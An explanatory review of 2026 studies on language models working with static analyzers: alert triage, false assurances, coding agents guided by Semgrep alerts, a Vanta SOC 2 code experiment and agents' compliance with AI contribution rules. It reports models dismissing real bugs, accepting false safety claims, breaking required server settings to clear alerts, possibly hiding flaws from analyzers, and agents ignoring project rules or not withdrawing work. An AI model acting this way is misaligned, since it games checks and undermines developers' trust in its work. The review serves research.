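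Li and colleagues compared their own system, EVIDENT, with filters in which a model makes the final decision. They used 200 alerts on Android drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. With GPT-5.5, the model-decided filters dismissed 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs (27.5–45%). These filters were still 2 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall than EVIDENT, because four-fifths of the alerts were false and a filter that dismisses alerts freely gets most of those right.

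In EVIDENT, the model writes a small C program that sets up the conditions under which the flagged code runs. A static analyzer called Frama-C/Eva then determines whether any possible input can cause the error. Analysing a whole driver this precisely would take too long, but the small program can be analysed in a reasonable time.

The model could still hide a bug by setting up the wrong conditions. In the audio driver, it might limit user input to numbers from 0 to 16, and the analyzer would correctly find no error in a program that no longer resembles the original. EVIDENT therefore lets the relevant numbers take every value their type allows, and checks that the small program covers the route in the original alert. It removes an alert only if these checks pass and the analyzer rules out the error.

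Across four models, EVIDENT removed 49–64% of the 160 false alarms and none of the 40 real bugs. LLM4PFA removed far more false alarms at Tencent, though the two studies used different code. The checks catch common mistakes in the small program but don't prove that it matches the original. The test also included only 40 real bugs, so it could easily fail to reveal a miss rate of several percent.

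*QASecClaw* (2026) describes a simpler precaution, which is to keep the whole batch of alerts if the call to the model fails, times out or returns an unreadable answer. This prevents a technical failure from silently discarding alerts about real vulnerabilities, but it doesn't catch readable answers that are wrong.

### When the tool vouches for the code

Some static analyzers give assurances as well as alarms. An assurance states that a piece of code is safe, for example that the program checks an index before using it. A pass from the AWS encryption rule is also an assurance. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether models examine assurances as carefully as they examine alarms.

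Liu and Gao used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities and their fixes. Each pair contains a vulnerable function and its patched version. An analyzer they wrote for the study listed the risky operations in each function, such as reading from an array. For each operation, it noted which conditions are certain to hold there and which protections the function does not guarantee. A model then read the function, with or without such notes, and judged it vulnerable or safe. They ran 16,572 of these audits across eleven model configurations from four companies.

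The code and the task stayed the same while the notes varied across six conditions.

| Notes shown to the model | Functions |
|---|---|
| None | Both versions |
| All true notes | Both versions |
| True notes on operations that the patch affects | Both versions |
| True notes on other operations | Both versions |
| False assurance that the missing check exists | Vulnerable version |
| False alarm that an existing check is missing or does not work | Patched version |

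Liu and Gao compared each false note with a true note about the same operation in the same function. Any note draws attention to the operation it mentions, so comparing a false note with no note would have mixed that effect with the effect of the false claim. One vulnerable function uses a number called pps_id as an array index without checking that it isn't negative. The true note reports the missing check, while the false note states that the function checks pps_id on line 12, which only returns an error code. A model can refute every false note by reading the function.

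Showing a model all the true notes raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. False assurances had a larger effect, reducing the share of vulnerable functions that deepseek-chat detected from 75% with true notes to 64%. Detection also fell significantly for four of seven other models, by 13 to 19 points, with the largest drops for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and they sometimes improved it. Deepseek-chat correctly cleared 67% of the patched functions when it had true notes and 79% when it had false alarms. It looked for checks that it was told were missing, found them and declared the functions safe. When it was told that a check existed, it tended to repeat the claim without verifying it. In its answers, it disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.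 These results apply to models that only give a verdict, since a model that edits code can break it to satisfy a false alert.

The comparison may slightly overstate how much false assurances sway models. On a vulnerable function, the true note names the missing check, so replacing it with a false assurance also removes a correct warning. That warning probably helped, since relevant true notes raised deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions by about 6 points over no notes, although this gain was not statistically significant.

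Accuracy also depends on how suspicious a model is to begin with. One that calls nearly everything vulnerable will catch most flaws whatever the notes contain. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards its own claim. Let *s* be the rise in "safe" verdicts on vulnerable functions when a false assurance replaces the true note, and *a* the rise in "vulnerable" verdicts on patched functions when a false alarm does. The asymmetry is

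*A* = *s* − *a*.

The asymmetry is zero if models follow both kinds of false note equally. Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, so they wrote down a prediction and tested it on seven new models. They kept the prediction in their own files and published it only after collecting the data. On average, *s* was 0.11 and *a* was −0.06, so false alarms moved verdicts in the opposite direction to the alarm. The mean asymmetry was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), and it was positive for six of the seven models.

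Most of the gap in the audits seems to come from whether the model checks a claim at all. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check every claim in a separate request, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Difficulty still plays some part. Among 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false alarm in 48 functions but every false assurance in only 36. False assurances may be harder to refute because showing that a check is missing requires searching the whole function, while one line is enough to show that a check exists.

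In the same exercise, Deepseek-chat also rejected 45% of the true concerns but only 2% of the true assurances. This tendency to reject true concerns may help explain why agents dismissed real vulnerabilities in the triage studies.

### Getting a model to check assurances

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. Rewording assurances as claims "to verify" initially raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%, but on 192 new pairs it raised detection only from 38% to 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. They had picked the best of four methods using the same functions that measured its success, which tends to overstate the chosen method's effect.

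Other changes to the prompt did little. Printing the cited line of code next to each note had no effect on false assurances, even though the line plainly contradicted the note. Removing all assurances didn't help either, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

The best method checked the claims in a separate request before the audit. In that first request, the model compared each claim with the code and quoted the lines that confirmed or contradicted it. In the second, it audited the function, given the confirmed claims followed by a separate list of the contradicted ones. Listing the contradicted claims worked better than deleting them.

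Liu and Gao fixed this method in advance and ran it once on 300 unseen pairs. For deepseek-chat, detection under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. For a second model, qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84% under false assurances and fell by 5 points with true notes, but neither change was significant. The method doubles the number of requests to the model, though the first one is short.

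The size of the drop also varied between samples. False assurances had not misled qwen-plus on the first set of functions, but they lowered its score by 11 points on the 300 new pairs. For deepseek-chat, the drop shrank from 11 points to 6 and was no longer significant. With the two sets pooled, each model's score dropped by about 8 points, but Liu and Gao had not planned that analysis.

All the functions were in C or C++, most were no longer than 150 lines, and the models saw each one in isolation. The notes came from a purpose-built analyzer, and a commercial tool's mistakes may be harder to spot. None of the audited models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and most ran with extended reasoning switched off. A coding agent can also open other files and run tests, which gives it more ways to catch a false assurance if it uses them.

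## Agents that obey false alarms

False alarms rarely misled the models in Liu and Gao's audits, but those models judged code without editing it. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) studied models that received an analyzer's alerts while writing code. These models often overcomplied, breaking programs to clear alerts that a developer might have ignored. Clearing the alerts usually did not make the programs measurably more secure.

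### Feeding alerts to a model as it writes

Lunghi and colleagues built a harness, a program that controls the model, which runs the static analyzer Semgrep each time the model finishes a line of Python. When Semgrep raises an alert, the harness stops the model, deletes the flagged code, inserts the alert into the model's input and lets the model continue from there. They tried two versions:

- **Comment.** The model writes a short comment before each block of code to announce what comes next. After an alert, the harness goes back to the last such comment and adds another, which begins "I will avoid this issue" and continues with Semgrep's message.
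- **Steering.** The harness deletes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds the alert to the end of the user's prompt. It includes a recommended fix, which GPT-5.2 had written in advance for each rule. The prompt tells the model to disregard any recommendation that would clash with what the task requires.

With Steering, if the same alert comes back, the harness deletes the whole program and starts again, because an early choice, such as importing a particular library, can keep leading the model to the same flagged line. After five rollbacks, the model finishes the program with the analyzer switched off.

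The study compared both versions with unguided generation and with three older methods that revise a finished program. FDSP gives the model a report from another analyzer, Bandit, and has it try several fixes until Bandit reports nothing. Lunghi and colleagues also ran FDSP with Semgrep. PromSec rewrites the program repeatedly to lower the number of weaknesses Bandit reports, but never shows the model the report. Self-Refine has the model criticise and revise its own code without an analyzer, so its results indicate how much a model can gain from revision alone.

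Two of the three models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Qwen2.5-72B, date from 2024. The third, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, is a much larger model from 2026.

### Three independent tests of security

Lunghi and colleagues used a separate security test for each of their three benchmarks, because scoring the programs with Semgrep or Bandit would have been circular.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Independent test of security | How alerts relate to the tasks |
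|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 140 short Python problems | Security tests run on the program | Analyzers rarely flag the solutions |
| BaxBench | 84 server applications | Real attacks on the running application | The most frequent alert contradicts the task |
| RiskyPy | 73 Python programs | GPT-5.1 reads the code and judges it | Analyzers flag most solutions |

RiskyPy should suit analyzer guidance best, because analyzers helped select its tasks. *RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) describes the selection for a version with 101 tasks. A language model drafted each task, and a small model then had to solve it with working code. Finally, GPT-4o mini wrote a solution, and the researchers kept the task only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged that solution.

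### How little an alert told

On SecEvalPlus, between 62% and 87% of the working programs that the models wrote without guidance failed a security test. The analyzers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of these insecure programs, so fixing every flagged flaw would still leave more than 94% of them insecure.

A checker with low recall can still be useful if its alerts point to insecure code. To test this, compare its precision with *b*, the share of all working programs that are insecure:

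lift = precision / *b*.

A lift of 1 means that flagged programs are insecure exactly as often as programs in general, so an alert provides no information. For DeepSeek on BaxBench, the lift was 0.94. Attacks succeeded against 22 of the 57 flagged working applications (38.6%), compared with 41.0% of all working applications. They succeeded against 46 of the 109 unflagged ones (42.2%), so the unflagged applications were slightly more likely to be exploitable.

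On RiskyPy, the analyzers caught 80% to 94% of the insecure programs, but only because they flagged most programs, secure or not. The lift was about 1.05, meaning that flagged programs were only about 5% more likely to be insecure than programs overall. The judge rated 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs secure. A few results were better, such as on BaxBench, where 68.0% of Qwen2.5-72B's flagged applications were exploitable, compared with 61.2% of all its working applications. The benchmarks' own tests can also miss flaws, so some alerts that look false may point to real weaknesses.

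Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, checked 1,080 model-written samples by hand and found 61% of them secure. Semgrep classified 60% as secure, but these were often different samples. Only 65% of Semgrep's reports and 61% of CodeQL's matched the human verdict, while labeling every sample secure would have matched it 61% of the time.

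Analyzers do better on some code. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, tested CodeQL on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 security-critical tasks in five languages. CodeQL flagged 34% of the insecure cases and 18% of the secure ones, so code it flagged was more likely to be insecure than code it didn't.

### The server that nothing could reach

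Each BaxBench application runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own network. The task requires the server to listen on the address 0.0.0.0, which means all network interfaces, because otherwise requests from outside the container cannot reach it.

One of Semgrep's rules flags this setting with a warning that it "could expose the server publicly", and Semgrep gives the rule a high confidence rating. The warning makes sense for a developer trying out a program on a laptop, but on BaxBench the server has to accept outside connections.

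Under Steering, this alert came up in 83 cases where the unguided program had worked. The models removed the required setting in 79 of them, despite the prompt's instruction to put the task first. Two of the three models removed it every time. A model that follows the alert typically makes the server listen on a loopback address, which accepts connections only from inside the same container. Semgrep then finds no problem in the program, but no user can reach it. A developer might not notice until the program is deployed.

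This failure looks like progress on several common measures. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that drew a Semgrep alert fell from 34.1% to 3.6%. The share that attackers could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, partly because attacks could not reach the server in some broken applications. But the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and withstood the attacks fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. With FDSP, no attack succeeded against any application, but only 2.4% of DeepSeek's applications worked, and none of the Qwen models' did.

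Lunghi and colleagues classify 16% to 26% of the cases with this alert as "Broke", depending on the model. This probably understates the damage, because they assign each case to the first category that fits, and "Did nothing" comes before "Broke". "Did nothing" includes every case where the unguided program was already secure, so it would include any case where Steering made a working, secure server unreachable.

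How the alert is presented to the model also seems to matter. Comment passes on only the analyzer's message, while Steering adds a recommended fix. With Comment, 68.3% of DeepSeek's BaxBench applications worked, slightly more than without guidance, and the number that drew a Semgrep alert stayed about the same. The models may therefore have been obeying Steering's recommendation as much as the alert, but the study did not test the two separately.

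The models did not obey every alert. Another rule flags requests to web addresses that the program determines while running, and many RiskyPy tasks require such requests. DeepSeek kept the flagged behavior in 53.4% of 73 cases.

### Clean programs and secure programs

On RiskyPy, the checker's scores differed greatly from the independent scores for the same programs. The table shows each model's results without guidance and then with Steering.

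| Model | Working, no alerts | Working, judged secure | Working |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 10.0% → 57.1% | 52.5% → 64.4% | 96.3% → 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.2% → 44.3% | 34.7% → 30.6% | 82.6% → 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 17.8% → 39.7% | 31.5% → 28.8% | 72.6% → 57.5% |

Steering improved DeepSeek's results by 47 percentage points according to the analyzers and by 12 according to the independent judge. False alarms explain much of the difference. Without guidance, DeepSeek wrote about 96 working programs per 100 tasks, and about 86 of them had alerts. The judge considered roughly 45 of those 86 secure. Clearing the alerts on these 45 raises the analyzers' score but cannot make the programs more secure by the judge's standard.

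Lunghi and colleagues made this comparison for four methods (Comment, Steering and both versions of FDSP) on all three models. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, by 12 to 48 percentage points. The share of working programs judged secure rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek. It fell in seven, but none of those falls was statistically significant. With only 73 tasks, the study could easily have missed a small real improvement.

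The judge is a language model, and people find these judgements difficult too. Two experienced engineers labelled the same 50 programs and agreed on only 33, and the judge matched them on 28 of those. When Le and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge source code on CWEval, it was right only 61% of the time, although that was a different model and a different task. The 64.4% figure is therefore uncertain, and so are the two significant gains, because both gains come from RiskyPy. BaxBench measures the damage with tests and attacks on the running application, so that result does not depend on a model's judgement.

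Other studies also find that analyzers can make code look better than it is. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) report in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* that static analyzers overestimated the security of code from three security-focused methods by 7 to 21 times. Their strict standard makes the ratio larger, because a program passed only if the analyzers, a model judge and the tests all agreed. But 37% to 60% of the outputs labelled secure did not work. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues had two small models repair their own code whenever Bandit flagged it. The share of programs without Bandit alerts rose from 10% to 53% for one model and from 5% to 59% for the other, but the share that worked roughly halved.

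Le and colleagues found no such gap for CodeQL. They had GPT-5.4 mini revise its CWEval solutions for up to five rounds and scored the results with hidden tests of function and security. Feedback from CodeQL raised the score CodeQL gave by 5.0 points and the hidden score by 6.7. These gains are small, about six and eight programs, and some of the hidden-score gain may come from fixing ordinary bugs. Feedback from a model that read the code raised the score that model gave by 16.0 points but did not improve the hidden score. An analyzer's score can therefore track real improvement, and replacing the analyzer with a model does not necessarily make the score more reliable.

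### What "Silenced" means

After Steering, some programs still worked and no longer triggered the alert but remained insecure. Lunghi and colleagues call this outcome "Silenced". It accounts for 8.6% to 12.1% of cases on RiskyPy. A case is one program paired with one rule that interrupted it.

A proper repair can count as "Silenced", because the security verdict applies to the whole program. Suppose Semgrep flags an unsafe XML parser and an unsafe way of loading data, and the model properly fixes both. If the program also contains a password that Semgrep missed, it is still insecure, and both repairs count as "Silenced". The name suggests that the model hid the flaw from the analyzer, perhaps by rewriting it in a form that the rule does not match, but the data cannot show how often that happened. The reported rate is an upper bound on how often a flaw survived the removal of its own alert.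 Because "Solved" requires the whole program to become secure, its rate is a lower bound on successful repairs.

### Where guidance helped

Steering did help DeepSeek on RiskyPy, and it used only 1.7 times as many output tokens (the units of text a model produces) as unguided generation. FDSP did slightly better, with 66.2% of programs working and judged secure, but used 9.8 times as many tokens as unguided generation. Across all models and benchmarks, Comment and Steering used 0.9 to 1.9 times as many tokens as unguided generation, while the older methods used up to 24.1 times as many. Steering saves less time than it saves tokens, because running the analyzer after every line made DeepSeek 3.4 to 9.6 times slower.

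Self-Refine reached 63.5% on the same tasks without an analyzer, though it used 18.3 times as many tokens. Much of DeepSeek's improvement was therefore possible without static analysis, and the main advantage of the alerts may have been to reduce token use.

The results also depended on the kind of fix a rule required. One rule requires replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safer version, which usually means changing a line or two. DeepSeek solved 30 of 99 such cases and broke 2, while Qwen2.5-72B solved 9 and broke 6. This was the only rule that helped more than one model. Another rule flags "eval", a function that runs text as code, and removing it often means restructuring the program around it. Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 of these cases and broke 23.

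Lunghi and colleagues conclude that developers should use guidance with capable models and pass on only alerts that have a local, unambiguous fix. The evidence supports the first recommendation better than the second. DeepSeek's best result was on "eval", where it solved 21 of 33 cases and broke none, so a strong model may not need the restriction to local fixes. However, only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules interrupted a program, and many of the cases are repeat runs of the same task. It is also unclear from the study whether DeepSeek did better because it is larger, newer or trained differently. Size alone didn't help within the older family, where Qwen2.5-72B gained no more than the model a fifth its size.

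### Newer models and complete agents

The study tested models that wrote single files and lacked the tools a coding agent uses to run a program and notice that it has stopped working. No experiment here repeats the binding test with a current agent, but some newer models follow other kinds of wrong feedback.

Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, gave five models 538 faulty Python programs with either a correct written diagnosis of the bug or a confidently worded one that pointed to the wrong part of the code. GPT-5.3 Codex repaired 518 programs with the correct diagnosis and 459 with the wrong one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the numbers were 485 and 323. When asked separately, the models usually identified the wrong diagnosis as wrong.

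Part of each drop comes from losing a helpful hint. A better comparison is with giving no diagnosis, and by that measure a wrong diagnosis clearly lowered the results of only the three open-weight models. The models also ran with little or no extended reasoning, and they were told directly to change a particular function, which leaves less room for doubt than an analyzer's warning.

In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) tested two complete agents, Codex and Claude Code, with five models. A simulated developer asked them ten times in a row to improve the structure of Java programs that were already clean. The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On a set of student programs, Claude Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it said no change was needed. Jiang and colleagues found these statements by keyword search, which may also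 have caught remarks about only part of the code. The agents were also doing what the developer had asked, so their edits are weaker evidence of overcompliance than the removal of a required network setting.

*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) reports that two small models, when repeatedly asked to fix bugs, found imaginary ones and broke correct programs. The researchers identified a pattern in the models' internal activity that corresponds to judging code faulty. Strengthening this pattern made the models fix more faulty programs but also break more correct ones, and weakening it reduced both effects.

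### Asking for better evidence

Telling the models to put the task first did not work, so Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing alerts that contradict the specification before the model receives them. In the network setting, a developer could do this by turning off one rule. They also suggest that a model should either fix the flagged code or use the specification to justify why the program needs the flagged behavior. They tested neither idea. The second would also let a model justify ignoring a correct alert, and models that triage alerts already dismiss some real flaws.

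Le and colleagues tested a different remedy, a system called FALCON that reports a flaw only after observing it in a running program. A model writes scripts that attack the new code. FALCON runs them and checks the program's behavior, using fixed rules first and a model for unclear cases. It discards any script that causes the harm itself instead of exposing a fault in the code. On CWEval inputs with known answers, FALCON wrongly flagged 2.7% of the secure cases, compared with 18% for CodeQL. Five rounds of FALCON's feedback raised the share of GPT-5.4 mini's solutions that passed hidden tests of both function and security from 61.3% to 86.6%.

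FALCON also helped full coding agents, though less. Le and colleagues added it to three agents, including Claude Code, on 186 tasks in real Python projects. With GPT-5.4, the share of patches meeting the benchmark's security criteria rose from 20.3% to 25.3%. The share meeting its functional criteria also rose, from 68.8% to 71.0%, so the agents did not have to break working code to improve security. But FALCON can report only flaws that its attacks expose, and about three-quarters of the patches still failed the security criteria.

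## Generated code tested against SOC 2

Semgrep's rule about network addresses broke the BaxBench servers, but it was precise enough for a program to test. SOC 2, a standard for companies that provide services such as storing other organisations' data, has no rules that precise, so anyone who wants to check code against it automatically must first decide what compliant code looks like.

### A standard without a checklist

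In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to Blanco and Best's written statement on cybersecurity and health benefit plans, management describes the company's system and asserts in writing that the controls are suitable, and the accountant reports whether that is true. A type 1 report covers only the design of the controls. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked throughout a stated period, and lists the accountant's tests and their results.

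The auditor measures the controls against the *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The title lists the five categories that a report can cover. Criterion CC6.1, for example, requires a company to protect its information with access controls "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, these objectives come largely from the company's own commitments to its customers, so the same code can satisfy the criterion at one company and fail it at another.

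Below each criterion, AICPA lists "points of focus", suggestions for what to consider. One of the ten for CC6.1 is to encrypt stored data when a company considers this appropriate to the risk it has assessed. Applying the criteria "requires judgment", and an auditor does not have to assess whether a company has addressed every point. As EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) explains, AICPA updated the points of focus that year without changing the criteria, and AICPA considers the points unlikely to be exhaustive for most companies.

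SOC 2 lets a company decide that some data does not need encryption, so an automatic check that fails every unencrypted database is stricter than SOC 2. Yet a program could pass many such checks and still break a promise in a customer's contract. A tool's score of 80% compliance with SOC 2 measures how well the code matches the tool designer's interpretation of SOC 2.

### The Vanta experiment

Vanta, which sells compliance software, published *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* in August 2026. The researchers gave four tasks to three of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5:

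- a command-line tool that stores files in Amazon S3;
- a service that lets users log in;
- a configuration for a database on RDS, Amazon's managed database service;
- a web program that accepts uploaded documents along with each user's name and email address.

Each model did each task twice, starting from an empty folder each time. The first prompt did not mention security. The second added one sentence saying that the data was sensitive and the program was subject to SOC 2, but did not name any controls. This produced 24 programs.

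Before generating any code, the researchers wrote a checklist of 12 to 15 items for each task and linked each item to one of the criteria. They scored the programs by inspecting the code without running it, so a score shows that a control is present but not that it works. They point out that the checklists are their own interpretation and a program scoring 100% would not necessarily pass an audit. They published the prompts, checklists and programs so that others can score the same code differently.

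The table shows the share of checklist items that each program satisfied, first without the SOC 2 sentence and then with it.

| Task | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 storage tool | 47% → 87% | 47% → 93% | 50% → 100% |
| Upload program | 50% → 92% | 50% → 100% | 75% → 100% |
| Database configuration | 77% → 100% | 77% → 100% | 88% → 100% |
| Login service | 86% → 86% | 79% → 86% | 86% → 89% |

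Scores ranged from 47% to 88% without the sentence and from 86% to 100% with it. Across all 12 pairs of programs, the gain ranged from 0 to 50 percentage points. Vanta's reported range of 23 to 50 points leaves out the login service, where the first two models gained 4 points on average, and Opus 5's 12-point gain on the database.

Each figure comes from a single program, and a model can write a different program each time it receives the same prompt, so a difference of one or two items may be chance. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 never differed by more than one item, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. The gains of three to seven items on the S3 tool and the upload program are less likely to be chance, but they were measured with only one wording of the extra sentence and one company's models.

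The empty folder may also have lowered the first set of scores. A model might treat a request with no existing code as a demonstration, but copy good practice from the surrounding code in a mature project. The researchers did not test this.

### What the models added without being asked

The researchers predicted that the models would do well on the login service and badly on cloud infrastructure. They expected scores of 40–60% on the database, but the first two models scored 77%, 30 points higher than on the S3 tool.

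Their revised explanation is that models include a control when that kind of code usually includes it. Programmers normally hash passwords when they write a login page, and the models did so without prompting. The database configuration used Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from a written description. Encryption, backups and protection against accidental deletion are settings in the same block of text that defines the database, and the models filled them in. The S3 tool, by contrast, needs only two commands to create a container and upload a file. Securing the container takes four more commands, and the tool runs without them.

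This explanation fits the four tasks, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results and have not tested it on new ones.

The S3 tool also scored low partly because the checklist marked programs down for omitting two protections that AWS applies by default. AWS's *Setting default server-side encryption behavior for Amazon S3 buckets* dates the automatic encryption of all new files to January 5, 2023, and AWS has blocked public access to new containers by default since April 2023. Counting both protections as satisfied raises the first two models from 7 of 15 items (47%) to 9 (60%) and narrows the gap with the database from 30 points to 17. It would also reduce the average gain from the SOC 2 sentence on this task from 43 points to about 30, assuming that the second set of programs already included both settings.

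The remaining omissions had real effects. Without the sentence, the S3 tools did not require encrypted connections, keep old versions of files, log who accessed them or set a date for deleting them.

### Controls that the prompt had to name

When the prompt included the SOC 2 sentence, the models added most of the missing controls, including some obscure database settings that the first two models had left out. The models could evidently add these controls but had not done so without that sentence.

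By contrast, no version of the login service included a hook for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, or a way to close the accounts of people who should no longer have access. The researchers conclude that a prompt has to name such controls individually, but they did not test whether naming them works.

Every login service also failed an item about cookies, the small files that a website stores in a user's browser. The item required settings that protect cookies from theft. But the services from the first two models and Opus 5 did not use cookies, so their failures were arguably false alarms. Opus 5's service would have scored 96% instead of 89% if the researchers had treated the item as inapplicable.

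Some programs satisfied an item without achieving its purpose. One item prohibited writing the database's master password directly into the configuration, and all six database configurations complied. But Terraform keeps a record of everything it creates, and it writes any password it handles into that record as readable text. Four configurations avoided this by having Amazon generate and store the password, so Terraform never received it. The other two generated a random password in Terraform, which exposed it. Opus 5 described the exposure in a comment but left the code as it was.

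In another example, both of Opus 4.8's versions of the upload program specified the exact release of a component that processes uploaded forms, which guards against tampering, but that release had a known vulnerability.

### The list of forbidden acts

Besides checking for required controls, the researchers looked for dangerous acts. Their first list had four: making storage public, storing passwords with weak protection or none, writing a secret into the code, and recording personal data in logs. They found none of these in the first 16 programs. The automatic scorer raised ten alerts, but all were false.

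The researchers suspected that the list was too short. After reading the programs, they added five kinds of flaw and scored the same files again. This time they found three serious flaws:

- Fable 5's upload program left a debugging tool switched on, which could let an attacker run any code on the server.
- The same program let anyone download users' documents without logging in.
- Opus 4.8's upload program also allowed downloads without a login, and one of its pages listed every user's name and email address.

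The study's text attributes these serious flaws to three programs, but its table of findings lists them in two. Those two are the only upload programs that the first two models wrote without the SOC 2 sentence. None of the three flaws appeared in the versions written with the sentence.

The researchers took the new items from a list of prohibitions they had generated from one organisation's SOC 2 controls, not from SOC 2 itself. SOC 2's criterion CC6.3, for example, requires a company to control access according to people's roles but does not mention download pages. The researchers chose the items after reading the code, so the three findings are weak evidence of how often such flaws occur. The findings do show that the first clean result was wrong, and checking against a longer list might reveal more flaws.

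Some feared flaws did not appear in the six upload programs. The researchers had estimated a roughly even chance that at least one would write a user's email address to its logs, but none did. None let an attacker reach other folders through a crafted file name either.

Many companies have other safeguards that inspect configurations before they take effect, and these could block an unencrypted database no matter who wrote the code. They offer less protection against the three flaws in the upload programs, because a tool that inspects cloud settings does not check whether a download page requires a login.

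### How the pattern scorer went wrong

The researchers first scored the code with a program that searched for text patterns, then corrected the results by hand. To check their corrections for bias, they had a separate AI model grade the first 16 programs without telling it which model had written them. They instructed this grader to judge what the code does rather than how it is worded.

The pattern scorer and the AI grader disagreed on 27 of 216 judgments. In 21 of these, only the scorer marked the item as failed, and in the other six, only the grader did. The scorer marked 59 failures in all and the grader marked 44, with 38 in common. If the grader was right each time, the scorer's precision in detecting failures was 64% (38/59) and its recall was 86% (38/44).

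The two agreed on 87.5% of judgments, but much of that agreement would have occurred by chance, because most items passed. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The scorer passed 73% of items and the grader 80%, so two unrelated raters with those habits would agree about 63% of the time. Kappa is then 0.66, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

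Many of the scorer's false failures penalised careful programming. One database configuration contained a test that rejected 0.0.0.0/0, the address range that would have opened the database to the whole internet. The scorer found that text and reported the database as open. It also flagged a sentence in the documentation explaining that the program rejects this range. Another configuration stored its backup period in a variable, with a default of 30 days and a minimum of 7, and failed because the scorer accepted only a number there. Some upload programs saved each file under a random name, which makes a crafted file name harmless, but failed because they never called the usual function for cleaning up names.

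An agent that overcomplied with these alerts could delete the test that rejects 0.0.0.0/0, which would satisfy the scorer but remove the protection.

The scorer made the opposite mistake with Opus 5's database configuration. The setting "skip_final_snapshot" determines whether Amazon deletes a database without saving a last copy, and the scorer looked for places where the code set it to "true". Opus 5 instead set it to the condition "not production". Because the environment was "dev" by default, the condition was true, and deleting the database would destroy its data. The scorer passed the item because the word "true" never appeared next to the setting.

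This flaw is milder than those in the upload programs, since production databases were safe and Opus 5 had documented the behavior. It matters more that the researchers found it by rechecking all of Opus 5's passes as well as its failures. For the first 16 programs, they had rechecked every failure but only the passes that the AI grader disputed. Nobody knows how many false passes remain among those programs, so their published scores may be slightly too high.

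The researchers recommend working out the final value of each setting before checking it, for example by having Terraform list what it would create. They built their scorer to be simple and did not test commercial tools, which may avoid some of these errors.

### Rules that agents never look up

The SOC 2 sentence was in the prompt, so the model was certain to receive it. A project's own rules are often in files that an agent has to find. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents look for these rules.

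Many open-source projects have adopted rules on AI-generated contributions. Yang and colleagues studied four kinds: bans on such contributions, and requirements to disclose AI use, to run certain checks before submitting, or to leave a particular step to a person. They selected 106 reported problems from 49 projects and asked four agents to fix them. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each had to produce a code change and a pull request description.

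Agents automatically load certain instruction files when they start. When the relevant rule was in another file, they opened that file in only 12 of 347 unaided runs (3.5%). Of 248 violations, 242 happened without the agent opening that file, and six happened even though it had.

The researchers then quoted the rule in a file that the agent loads automatically. Separately, they let agents finish without help, then sent each one that had broken the rule a single message that named the rule and asked for a correction. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance among the four agents.

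| Rule | Unaided | Rule quoted | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not submit AI-generated work | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0% | Not measured | 0–33% |

Quoting the rule helped three of the four agents disclose their use of AI, but it had almost no effect on whether they ran the required checks. This result is a reason for caution about Vanta's proposed fix, a file of SOC 2 instructions that the agent loads at the start of each session. Vanta has not tested the file, and a rule in a file may have less influence than one quoted in the prompt.

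A direct correction worked much better for rules that added a step than for rules that required agents to withdraw finished work. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in only one of 25 unaided runs, but in all 27 runs that received a correction. When told that a project banned AI contributions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its work in 7 of 30 cases and GPT-5.5 in none.

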